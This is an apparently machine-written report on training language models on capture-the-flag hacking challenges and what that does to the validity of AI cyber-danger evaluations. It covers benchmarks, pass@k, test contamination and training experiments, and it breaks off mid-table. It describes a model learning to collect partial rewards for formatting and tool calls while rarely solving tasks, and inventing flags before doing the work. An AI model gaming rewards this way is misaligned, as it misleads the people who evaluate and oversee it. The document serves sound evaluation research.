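# Reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag tasks and the validity of AI cyber evaluations

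## How capture-the-flag challenges came to serve as both tests and training

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle. Its author prepares a target, such as a program, an encrypted file or a small website, and hides a short string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in it. Players solve the puzzle by recovering the flag. Students and professionals use these challenges to learn computer security, and teams compete at them for points and prizes. In Jeopardy-style competitions each challenge stands alone, whereas in attack-defence competitions teams protect their own machines while attacking everyone else's. Benchmarks for AI models draw on the Jeopardy style.

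Researchers and AI developers began giving these puzzles to language models to test how well they could hack. Some now also use the puzzles to train models to hack better, which requires changing very little.

### One challenge from start to finish

In an invented challenge called Night Porter, the description reads, "The porter at the botanical garden scrambles his notes. On his shift, everything moves along three places. Recover the flag, in the form flag{...}." The challenge comes with one file, `note.txt`, which contains a single line: `iodj{wxols_ehg}`.

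A language model cannot open a file on its own, so the evaluator wraps it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a limit on steps. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it inside a sealed container, and the output goes back to the model. Here the model lists the files and then prints the note. The line has the shape of a flag but the wrong letters. The model compares `iodj` with `flag` and works out that each letter is three places too late in the alphabet. It writes a short script to move every letter back, gets `flag{tulip_bed}` and submits that. A checking program compares the submission with the stored answer and finds a match. The full record of the attempt, including the model's reasoning, commands and outputs, is called a trajectory.

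Harder challenges start and end the same way but require more steps in between. In one task from the Cybench benchmark, a login page asks for one-time passwords, and the agent has to find credentials left in the source files and combine them with a flaw in how the page checks the password. The checker doesn't examine these steps, so a flag earns the same mark whether the model worked it out, guessed it or remembered it from a web page. Benchmark designers block the shortcuts they can. In the login task, the files that the agent can read contain a dummy flag, and the real one is only on the server that the agent must attack.

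Competitions sort challenges by the skill they demand.

- **Web** challenges turn on flaws in a site or its server.
- **Cryptography** challenges, like Night Porter, turn on weak or badly used encryption.
- **Binary exploitation**, which players call "pwn", means finding an input that makes a running program misbehave and give up control.
- **Reverse engineering** means working out what a compiled program does without its source code.
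- **Forensics** means recovering data from disk images, network recordings or damaged files.

Most competitions add a miscellaneous category for whatever is left.

### Three public benchmarks

Much of the evidence on AI models and CTF challenges comes from three public collections. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues introduced InterCode-CTF in a 2023 workshop paper, *Language Agents as Hackers*. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) based *NYU CTF Bench* on the competition that New York University runs during its annual Cybersecurity Awareness Week (CSAW). Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built *Cybench* to cover the professional level that the other two lacked.

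| Benchmark | Challenges | Source | Level | Yardstick of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | picoCTF | High school | The authors' own solving time, 3.5 minutes on average |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | CSAW, 2017–2023 | University | Points from 1 to 500, set by the challenge writers |
| Cybench | 40 | HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert, 2022–2024 | Professional | Time of the fastest human team, from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes |

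InterCode-CTF is the easiest of them and was the quickest to make, and two of its authors assembled it in six hours. A third of its tasks are "general skills" exercises, and only two are web challenges, because the environment had no browser. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks, and it solved a task either within a few turns or not at all. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* excludes ten tasks as erroneous, and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) leaves out some that no one could solve as given, so success rates reported on InterCode-CTF may be based on different numbers of tasks. Researchers still use the set, and *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it to test small models.

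Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges for NYU CTF Bench and kept the 200 that they could set up and confirm as solvable. About half of the 200 are cryptography (52) or reverse engineering (51) challenges.

Cybench is smaller but has a more objective scale of difficulty. It records how long the first human team took to solve each task, and that time was a good predictor of what the models of 2024 could do. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks without hints, and no model working without hints solved a task that had taken the fastest humans more than 11 minutes. Frontier models have since come close to the top of the scale. Cybench draws on recent competitions to limit train-test overlap, meaning anything that the training data and the test share. Earlier results from the CSAW finals gave reason for caution. A version of Claude 3 had beaten the median human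 score on the 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which were held after its training data ended.

### Counting successes over several attempts

A language model that fails a challenge once may solve it on the next try, so evaluators often run each challenge several times. The usual summary is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Run n attempts, count the c that succeed, and ask what share of all possible sets of k attempts contains a success:

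pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a model makes four attempts at Night Porter and one succeeds. Pass@1 is 0.25. Four attempts form six pairs, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. Chen and colleagues showed that the textbook formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is biased when p is itself an estimate. With the measured 0.25 as p, it would give a pass@2 of 0.44.

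The choice of k can affect a score as much as the choice of model. OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each CTF challenge and reports pass@12. By the formula above, a challenge that the model solves in 2 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.125 and a pass@12 of 0.95. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model, with a Python tool, solved 92% of the paper's 50 test challenges at least once in eight attempts, but only 38% in five or more of the eight.

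A large k is appropriate for modeling an attacker who can retry without penalty and can tell when an attempt has worked, but much less so for modeling an attack on a monitored network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

### From grading to training

Reinforcement learning (RL) also starts from attempts and scores. The model tries a task, a grader returns a number (the reward), and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader needs no human judgement when a program can check the answer, as with mathematics problems with known answers or code that comes with tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the usual form of this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" as a reward of 0 or 1, minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the version it started from.

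CTF challenges suit this kind of training just as well. Muzsai and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. One pass of their loop, applied to Night Porter, would go as follows.

1. **Attempt.** The model tries the challenge eight times, with up to four rounds of running Python code in each attempt.
2. **Flag check.** The checker compares each submission with the stored flag. Say three of the eight match.
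3. **Reward.** Those three attempts earn 1 and the other five earn 0, for a group average of 0.375. The successes stand 0.625 above the average and the failures 0.375 below it.
4. **Update.** The training program raises the probability of what the model wrote in the above-average attempts and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the others. Then the next challenges come up.

In the actual experiment, each step covered four challenges, with 32 attempts in total, and training ran for about 250 steps. The update equally reinforces the insight that cracked the cipher and everything else the model did in a successful attempt. If the three successful attempts all began with a search for a line containing curly brackets, that habit becomes more likely too.

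What a model learns therefore depends heavily on which actions are rewarded. In the same experiment, Muzsai and colleagues gave a reward of 1.0 for the right flag, plus 0.1 for an answer in the right format, 0.2 for a well-formed tool call and 0.5 for code that ran without error. On hard challenges, the model found correct flags so rarely that it learned to collect the smaller rewards instead. The researchers restricted training to easy challenges and added penalties for inventing a flag before doing any work.

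The flag check in step 2 is the same one that scores a benchmark. Yang and colleagues already call the score in InterCode-CTF a reward, assigning 1 for the correct flag and 0 when the agent runs out of turns. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) likewise describes a tool for submitting the flag and a built-in evaluator that returns the reward. A developer can train on the same task by passing the reward to the update step instead of just recording it in a results table, and the container, tools and checker can stay the same. The task, container and checker then make up an RL environment.

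In the 2024 paper that introduced their benchmark, Shao and colleagues pointed out that models could attempt challenges repeatedly and that success could serve as a signal for improving the models. But a few hundred hand-made challenges are too few for much training. Muzsai and colleagues therefore used a generator that produces 50 types of cryptographic challenge with random keys and flags. They used 5,000 of these challenges for training and kept 50 others, checked by hand, as a held-out test, meaning challenges used only for scoring. Even with no challenge in both sets, the two have a great deal in common because they belong to one task family, with the same generator, flag format and repertoire of ciphers. Commercial developers disclose much less about their own training on security tasks.

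### Why the score became a warning sign

CTF scores were part of risk assessment well before this. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, lists CTF challenges among its tests for "dangerous capabilities" and describes those tests as an early warning system. The models solved entry-level challenges but struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning.

Governments also began testing models on capture-the-flag challenges. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, published results for five models on 83 challenges from picoCTF, 12 from CSAW and 10 that its own experts had written and kept private. AISI said it wanted to study whether models could perform basic operations used in cyber attacks. The best models solved more than half of the high-school challenges but made little progress on the university-level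 ones. The format suited an institute that tests many models because each challenge has a fixed flag, which allows automatic grading, and the competitions already offer challenges at graded levels of difficulty.

OpenAI has used CTF scores in planning safeguards for its models. Late in 2025, its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that CTF scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model's dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards. A model at that level removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

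Evaluators use CTF scores as evidence of how dangerous a model is because getting the flag requires finding and exploiting a weakness, a skill real intruders also need. OpenAI reviewed past incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required advanced exploits, end-to-end automation of the attack, and consistent execution. A model that cannot solve the challenges is therefore probably unable to cause such harm, while solving most of them is reason to examine a model more closely. Zhang and colleagues write that CTF challenges range from toy problems to accurate simulations of professional hacking, and that "carefully chosen" ones can stand in for real hacking tasks.

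By this reasoning, a low score is more informative than a high one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) pairs professional-level CTF challenges with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, and with a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps. It describes strong results on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level, in part because CTF challenges test isolated skills along attack paths laid out in advance. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three thresholds, and OpenAI treated the model as High because the company could no longer rule that level out. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had done equally well on the CTF test but had fallen short on consistency. AISI also now reports CTF results alongside simulated multi-step attacks, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

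All of this assumes that performance on the puzzles reflects a wider skill. In 2024, AISI used ten private challenges to check one threat to that assumption, that models might have read the published solutions. The models did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, so AISI concluded that leaked solutions were unlikely to explain the results. But a private CTF challenge still has a planted weakness, a solution that someone has confirmed to exist, and a flag that confirms success, and a model trained on thousands of other CTF challenges has had practice with all of these.

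When a model has been trained to solve CTF challenges, its score on supposedly unseen ones is harder to interpret. The model may have memorised part of the test, learned how such puzzles work, or become better at attacking real systems, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

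## What a held-out score measures when the task family is a training goal

When a developer trains a model on CTF challenges, a good score on a held-out test shows only that the model did not get it by memorising the answers during that training. The held-out challenges can still be almost identical to ones the model trained on.

### A ladder of overlap

Overlap ranges from very specific to very general. Suppose the test set includes Night Porter, the invented cipher puzzle. A writeup is the explanation a player publishes after solving a challenge.

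| What training and test share | What the training data contained | Does a random held-out split remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same challenge | Night Porter itself, with its flag | Yes |
| The same challenge, through a writeup | A player's blog post explaining that every letter has moved three places | Only if someone also filters out writeups |
| The same competition, author or generator | Other puzzles by the same author, who is fond of shift ciphers | No |
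| The same format and tools | Thousands of puzzles with a planted weakness, a terminal and a flag in curly brackets | No |
| The same underlying skill | Practice at recognising and breaking weak ciphers of any kind | No, and it shouldn't |

The test is supposed to measure the skill in the last row. Familiarity with an author or a format can also raise the score, but it may not help much against a real target.

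A random split almost guarantees that kind of familiarity. Suppose one author wrote ten of the challenges in a pool, and each challenge has a one-in-five chance of going into the test set. If one of that author's challenges is in the test set, the chance that the other nine are there too is 0.2^9, or about one in two million, so the model has almost certainly practised on the same author's work. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how agents exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found this to be one of the most prevalent types of leak, in which samples from a common source fall on both sides of the split.

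Developers can also search the training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a search catches copies and close paraphrases, but the training tasks and test items can still share a format. Several of the benchmarks were versions of Terminal-Bench, where an agent works at a command line, much as it does in the training tasks. Even copies can be hard to catch. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) calls it "surprisingly difficult" to define when a test item counts as contaminated, and concludes that many prominent model releases underestimated the effect of contamination, probably because their measures missed cases.

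A stricter approach is to hold out whole groups of tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends splitting by environment as well as by task, ideally with different websites and task types in the test set. For CTFs, that could mean holding out an entire competition. The training and test tasks would still all contain a flag and a planted weakness.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe a careful split of this sort in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify, on 264 high-school, college and uncategorised challenges, and kept the professional ones for testing. Their agent could browse the web, so they blocked every domain they found that held writeups or source code for the challenges. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag or, in most cases, its name.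 These blocks address writeups the agent might look up, but not any the model had read in its original training. Because they split the challenges by difficulty, the same competition could supply challenges for both training and testing.

Information about a test can also reach a model without any test item entering the training data, as when a team tries twenty training recipes and keeps the one with the best CTF score. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated use of the same held-out set as a separate kind of leak. However, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites empirical studies in which reusing a benchmark often caused less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Wallace and colleagues guarded against leakage from reuse by using Cybench, minus a few overlapping challenges, to decide when to stop training, and the professional set for the final score.

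Researchers disagree about how much of this to call contamination. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) warns of contamination from exposure to a test's "particular data distribution" as well as to its individual items, and training on CTFs exposes a model to that distribution. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) separates contamination from training on the test task, meaning any use of knowledge about a test to shape training, and treats the latter as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. This distinction is more useful for CTFs, because a model that has practised the format keeps that advantage even when filtering removes memorised flags.

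### How far the prediction goes wrong

An evaluator compares CTF scores (C) with success rates against real targets (R), both in percent, across models that had no CTF training. Among these models, each extra point of C goes with b extra points of R, and the evaluator uses that slope to predict R for new models.

Now a developer trains a model on CTFs, which raises C by dC and R by dR. The evaluator's prediction rises by b·dC. If the prediction was right before the training, it is now off by

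error = b·dC − dR

A positive error means that the evaluator overestimates the model.

In an invented example, b is 0.5 and training lifts C from 40 to 80. The evaluator therefore expects R to rise by 20 points, but it rises by only 8. The prediction is 12 points too high, even though no test challenge leaked and the training made the model better at real attacks.

The slope fails because the score rose for a different reason. Among models without CTF training, those with higher scores are probably more capable in general, and general capability also helps against real targets. CTF training can also raise C in narrower ways, for instance by teaching the model to expect a planted weakness and to stop once it has a flag. Let t be dR/dC, the points of real success gained per point of CTF score. The error is then (b − t)·dC, and in the example t is 0.2. The old prediction holds only if each point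 of score gained by training brings as much real success as a point did among the untrained models. Transfer, meaning improved performance on tasks outside the family, isn't enough by itself.

Studies outside security suggest that gains from training transfer partially to new environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment at a time, such as a simulated shop, and tested them in others. The agents usually improved in the new environments too, but by much less than in the one they trained in.

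The error can also go in the opposite direction, because C cannot exceed 100 and R can keep rising after C stops. The next example follows the same invented model through two more generations.

| Model | C | Predicted R | Actual R | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before CTF training | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| After CTF training | 80 | 40 | 28 | +12 |
| Next generation | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Generation after that | 100 | 50 | 70 | −20 |

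The prediction for the next generation is exactly right, but only by coincidence, because the ceiling has hidden as much progress as the training had exaggerated. After that, dC is zero and the evaluator misses every further gain in R. The test is then saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them.

Estimating b is also difficult, because the evaluator has to know which models had no CTF training. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models and found that the developers of only nine reported overlap between training and test data. Outsiders cannot measure the overlap without the training data. If some of the supposedly untrained models were trained on CTFs, the slope already mixes the two kinds of gain.

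### The same problem in question-answering benchmarks

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured a similar distortion in two of the most influential benchmarks of 2022 to 2024: MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions about world knowledge, and GSM8K, which sets multi-step mathematics problems. They compared 56 base models, which have not been fine-tuned into chat assistants, according to whether they were trained before or after November 2023. Around that time, developers had begun to report practices such as adding instruction data to the general training mix. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored an average of 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

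The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After this, the newer models no longer had a lead. Older models improved a lot, some of them from chance level, while newer ones improved little, as one would expect if the newer models had already had similar practice.

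To test that explanation, the researchers tried to create the gap themselves using only older models. They fine-tuned copies of the larger ones on the practice material. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, but this lead also disappeared after both groups trained further on the same material.

Their experiment with formats is the most relevant to CTFs. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, normally use "cloze" scoring, where the model is given no list of options and its answer is the completion to which it assigns the highest probability. The researchers rewrote both as multiple-choice tests and switched MMLU from multiple choice to cloze scoring.

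| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze scoring | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | about 7 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions were the same in both formats but the gap appears in only one, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain it. The newer models were better at multiple choice. In CTF challenges, the flag and the assurance that a solution exists are equivalent to the list of options.

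These models answered questions rather than operating computers, and they practiced by imitating examples. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found much the same using reinforcement learning. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with versions that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher. They then gave every model a short course of RL, first on one problem with a known answer and then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. Most of the lead disappeared. A version trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, so the procedure doesn't make all models score alike.

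The two results show that practice with a type of task can account for most of an apparent difference in ability, even when nobody has leaked the test, though neither gives a number that applies to CTFs.

### Giving every model the same training

To fix the problem caused by task-specific training, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training afterwards, and it became standard.

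Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the remedy on 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. Rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much more closely. The average Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put a given pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%.

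Doing this for agents on CTF challenges would be much harder. Zhang and colleagues needed at least 1,000 training examples for each benchmark, but InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench contain 340 challenges between them. A generator like the one Muzsai and colleagues used can supply thousands of challenges, but only in cryptography. The choice of practice material also affects the result. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on four different sets of 1,000 examples, its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points.

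Their own method needs almost no training data, but it relies on a majority vote among the model's answers, which they say doesn't suit tasks such as writing code. They haven't yet tried it on agents. A CTF checker would provide a more reliable reward than a vote, but using it on the test challenges would mean training on the test with its answers, which is contamination in the strict sense.

Training every model before testing it also takes a lot of time and computation. For a very small model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel found that their RL procedure took 6.6 times as long as testing the model directly, and supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long. An agent's attempt at a CTF challenge takes far more computation than a short mathematics answer. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, said they did not have the capacity to give every comparison model the same training. An outside evaluator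 usually can't retrain a closed model at all, and every retrained copy would be a hacking tool that someone has to keep secure.

Equal training therefore looks practical for small open-weight models and for a developer comparing its own models. Comparing frontier models from rival companies this way would require the companies' cooperation. Equal training would make the comparison fairer, but evaluators still wouldn't know what a score of 80 implies about real targets until they measured R for some of the CTF-trained models and estimated a new slope from them.

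### The case for training before a danger test

So far CTF training has appeared as a source of error, but there is a good argument that danger tests need it.

CTF training can teach a model real security skills, just as it does for people. A model that has learned to analyse an unfamiliar program can also do so outside a competition. Some of what looks like familiarity with the format may also be useful in real attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits, guessing too soon and abandoning promising approaches. CTF training that corrected these weaknesses would presumably make the model more dangerous as well as raise its score.

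A danger test should also estimate what a model could do for someone who prepares it well. Evaluators therefore try to bring out the model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training, a process called elicitation. Anyone with the expertise and the money can train an open-weight model on CTFs. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss as an attacker with strong RL skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars might, though its gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error. An evaluator who tests only the unprepared model may underestimate the capability available to such an attacker.

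The underestimate can be large. Wang and Heckel's RL procedure raised Gemma-3-1B's score on a test of clinical diagnosis from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B's from 69.4% to 86%. They attribute the low initial scores to unfamiliarity with the task, not to a lack of medical knowledge. If a model fails CTF challenges for the same reason, training on the task family makes the measurement more accurate.

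This is a convincing reason to train a model before testing how dangerous it could become. But it doesn't show that a CTF score indicates the same real-world ability after training as before, because training on CTFs elicits performance on CTFs. An attacker preparing a model for real intrusions would want to train it on real intrusions. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their work, since their training set contained no real-world zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who would have to fix them. A model can therefore be close to its best on CTFs while still having much room to improve at real intrusions. An evaluator may then overestimate what the model can do now and still underestimate what it could do after a determined attacker trained it further.

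### Which uses of the score survive

Ruling out danger is the use of held-out scores that remains most valid after CTF training, and the training makes a low score stronger evidence. An untrained model may fail because it is unfamiliar with the tools or the format. If it still fails after plenty of practice and many attempts, it probably lacks the skills. Wallace and colleagues call poor performance on CTFs and simulated networks a strong indicator that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out cyberattacks on its own. This test is of little help with frontier models, which now score near the top of the public benchmarks. It is more useful for smaller models, including those that anyone can download and train further.

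Rankings are reliable only among models with similar preparation. In the invented example, the CTF-trained model scores 80 and succeeds against 28% of real targets. By the original slope, a model without CTF training that scores 60 would succeed against 30%, so the ranking puts the slightly less dangerous model 20 points ahead.

The same problem affects trends, since each new model may have had more CTF training than the last. OpenAI's CTF scores rose steeply in late 2025. How much of that rise carries over to real attacks depends partly on how training changed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which can't be determined from the scores. When scores are close to the maximum, readers are more likely to underestimate progress, because scores can level off while models keep improving.

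On its own, a high score is still not enough to confirm that a model is dangerous. An evaluator could in principle correct the score for CTF training by using t in place of b, but finding t requires measuring the model's success on real targets, which would itself be better evidence of danger than the corrected score.

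## Controlled experiments that train models on CTF tasks

The most direct way to find out what CTF training teaches a model is to test the model before and after training. Several research groups have done this with open-weight models. They reported gains from zero to about 80 percentage points, and the gains were generally largest on tests that closely resemble the training tasks.

### Imitating successful attempts

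*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CTF-Dojo, a training collection of 658 challenges from 50 competitions between 2011 and 2025. The researchers took the challenges from the public archive of pwn.college, a teaching site developed by Arizona State University. The collection has 228 cryptography challenges but only 21 web challenges.

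An expert can take up to an hour to get an old challenge running again. The researchers instead had a language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, write the set-up files for each container, and 650 of the 658 containers passed automatic checks in three separate runs.

Two models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3-0324, served as teachers. Together they made 12 attempts at each of the 658 challenges, with up to 40 turns per attempt, and solved 274 of them, producing 1,006 successful trajectories. The researchers kept at most two trajectories per challenge so that easy challenges would not dominate, which left 486. They trained three smaller Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on these.

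This method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, discards failed attempts and trains the student model to imitate the successful ones. Unlike in RL, the student makes no attempts of its own during training and learns nothing from failures. Zhuo and colleagues name RL as a next step. They counted an attempt as successful if it obtained the flag, so attempts that reached the flag by a shortcut could stay in the training data.

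The teacher models failed most of the challenges, so the researchers gave them hints. They collected 8,361 writeups, matched 252 of them to 150 of the challenges, removed any flags and added the text to the prompt. In a comparison of six models, hints raised the average number of solved challenges from 168 to 217. The researchers then deleted the hints from the trajectories, and two researchers read a fifth of the results to check that no trace of them remained. The student model therefore trains on trajectories that follow a good line of attack but don't show where the idea came from.

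The researchers also varied the containers between attempts by changing port numbers, file paths, timestamps and installed packages, adding irrelevant code, and generating new flags where the challenge allowed it. In four attempts per challenge, DeepSeek solved 217 challenges in varied containers and 156 in fixed ones. Zhuo and colleagues take this as confirmation that variety prevents overfitting to details of the environment, but the teachers were not being trained between attempts, so they could not overfit. A simpler explanation, which the researchers also mention, is that new settings sometimes repaired a container that the automatic set-up had misconfigured. One could test for overfitting by training one student on fixed containers and another on varied ones.

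The 32B model improved on all three public benchmarks.

| Test | Tasks | Before training | After training | Net gain in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% | 16 |
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% | 11 |
| Cybench | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 5 |
| All three | 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% | 32 |

The 12.5-point gain on Cybench means the model solved seven tasks instead of two. If training had no effect, a task whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. In the case most favourable to training, the trained model kept both of its original solutions and added five. Five changes in the same direction would still happen by chance one time in 16. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% interval for the gain of roughly −1 to 26 points. The untrained 14B model solved five tasks, and both models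 solved seven after training, so the starting score of two may also have been low by chance.

The combined result is much firmer. The gain of 9.9 points over 323 tasks is nearly three times its standard error, and the 8B and 14B models each gained 5.6 points. The 32B model's score also rose almost linearly as the researchers added trajectories, and it showed no sign of levelling off at 486.

The two published versions of *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* report different figures for the largest gain. The current paper gives 9.9 percentage points, and the ICML 2026 abstract gives 11.6. Both report a best score of 31.9%. If the larger gain refers to the same model, its baseline in the conference version was about 20.3% instead of 22.0%.

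### Overlap between CTF-Dojo and its tests

Zhuo and colleagues removed three challenges from CTF-Dojo because the tests also contained them. But the training collection still draws on competitions behind all three tests. The paper's appendix lists challenges from CSAW, the source of NYU CTF Bench; picoCTF, the source of InterCode-CTF; and SekaiCTF and HKCERT, two of the four sources of Cybench.

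The appendix records which challenges each teacher solved, so readers can see which ones could have influenced the student. Neither teacher solved any of the picoCTF or SekaiCTF challenges, so those produced no trajectories, but several CSAW and HKCERT challenges did.

Eleven CSAW challenges in the training collection are almost certainly also in NYU CTF Bench, though only a comparison of the files would confirm it. Their names, such as `bananascript`, `grumpcheck` and `almost_xor`, match apart from spaces and underscores, and all eleven come from years that the benchmark covers. The teachers solved six of the eleven. If the appendix predates the removal of the three challenges, at least three of those six would have remained.

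That is contamination in the strict sense, and it could affect the NYU result. The trained 32B model solved 11 more tasks than the untrained one, so six familiar challenges could account for about half the gain. Checking this would require a list of the tasks the model solved after training.

The InterCode-CTF gain is better evidence of transfer. It is the largest gain in number of tasks, and none of the training trajectories came from picoCTF, the source of the InterCode-CTF challenges. Practice on other competitions therefore helped the model with picoCTF challenges, though the test shares its format and tools with the training data. The tools match very closely because the researchers recorded the teacher models in the same scaffold they used for testing, with the same limit of 40 turns.

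Cyber-Zero, an earlier project by the same group, suggests that running the challenges isn't essential to such gains. Language models wrote its 9,464 training trajectories without a live target, inventing the output of each command. Zhuo and colleagues report that a 32B model trained on these trajectories averaged 33.4% on the same tests, compared with 31.9% for CTF-Dojo. CTF-Dojo used about a twentieth as many trajectories, which the researchers present as evidence for the value of real execution. But the two sets also differ in their challenges and in how the researchers produced the trajectories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of execution. It does show that training on simulated attacks can raise a model's scores on CTF benchmarks by about ten points.

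### Reinforcement learning on generated ciphers

Muzsai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Random-Crypto, their set of generated ciphers, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO for mathematics. It is a variant of an older method that trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same task, as in the Night Porter example, where three of eight attempts earn a reward of 1. The calculation has three steps.

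1. **Compare within the group.** The advantage of attempt i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / sd, where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and the standard deviation (sd) are those of the eight rewards. For Night Porter, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, each success has an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77.
2. **Update the model.** Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Let ρ be the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A). With ε at a common setting of 0.2, making a token from a successful attempt more than 20% likelier brings no further benefit. This keeps one lucky group from changing the model too much.
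3. **Limit the drift.** Most versions also subtract the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

If all eight attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often when success is rare. If only capturing the flag earned a reward, the model would learn nothing from groups in which every attempt failed. These would make up 43% of groups at a 10% success rate, about the rate at the start of this experiment, and 6% at the 30% rate the model reached by the end.

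Muzsai and colleagues also rewarded correct formatting and code that ran, so rewards usually varied within a group, which gave the model something to learn from. The model learned these skills first. The share of its code that ran without error rose from 39% to about 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps, and correctly formatted answers rose from 40% to nearly 80% in the first 50. The rate of correct flags climbed slowly throughout the 250 steps. At the start, the model often wrote a suitable program and then invented an answer without waiting for the result, so some of the improvement came from doing this less.

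The researchers trained three versions: one with hints throughout, one with no hints, and one with hints for only the first 130 steps. They tested the trained models on generated challenges, 120 picoCTF challenges, and 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography.

| Training | Generated challenges, pass@8 (gain) | picoCTF, pass@8 (gain) | Multiple choice, pass@8 (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints throughout | 0.90 (+0.80) | 0.18 (+0.11) | 0.04 (0.00) |
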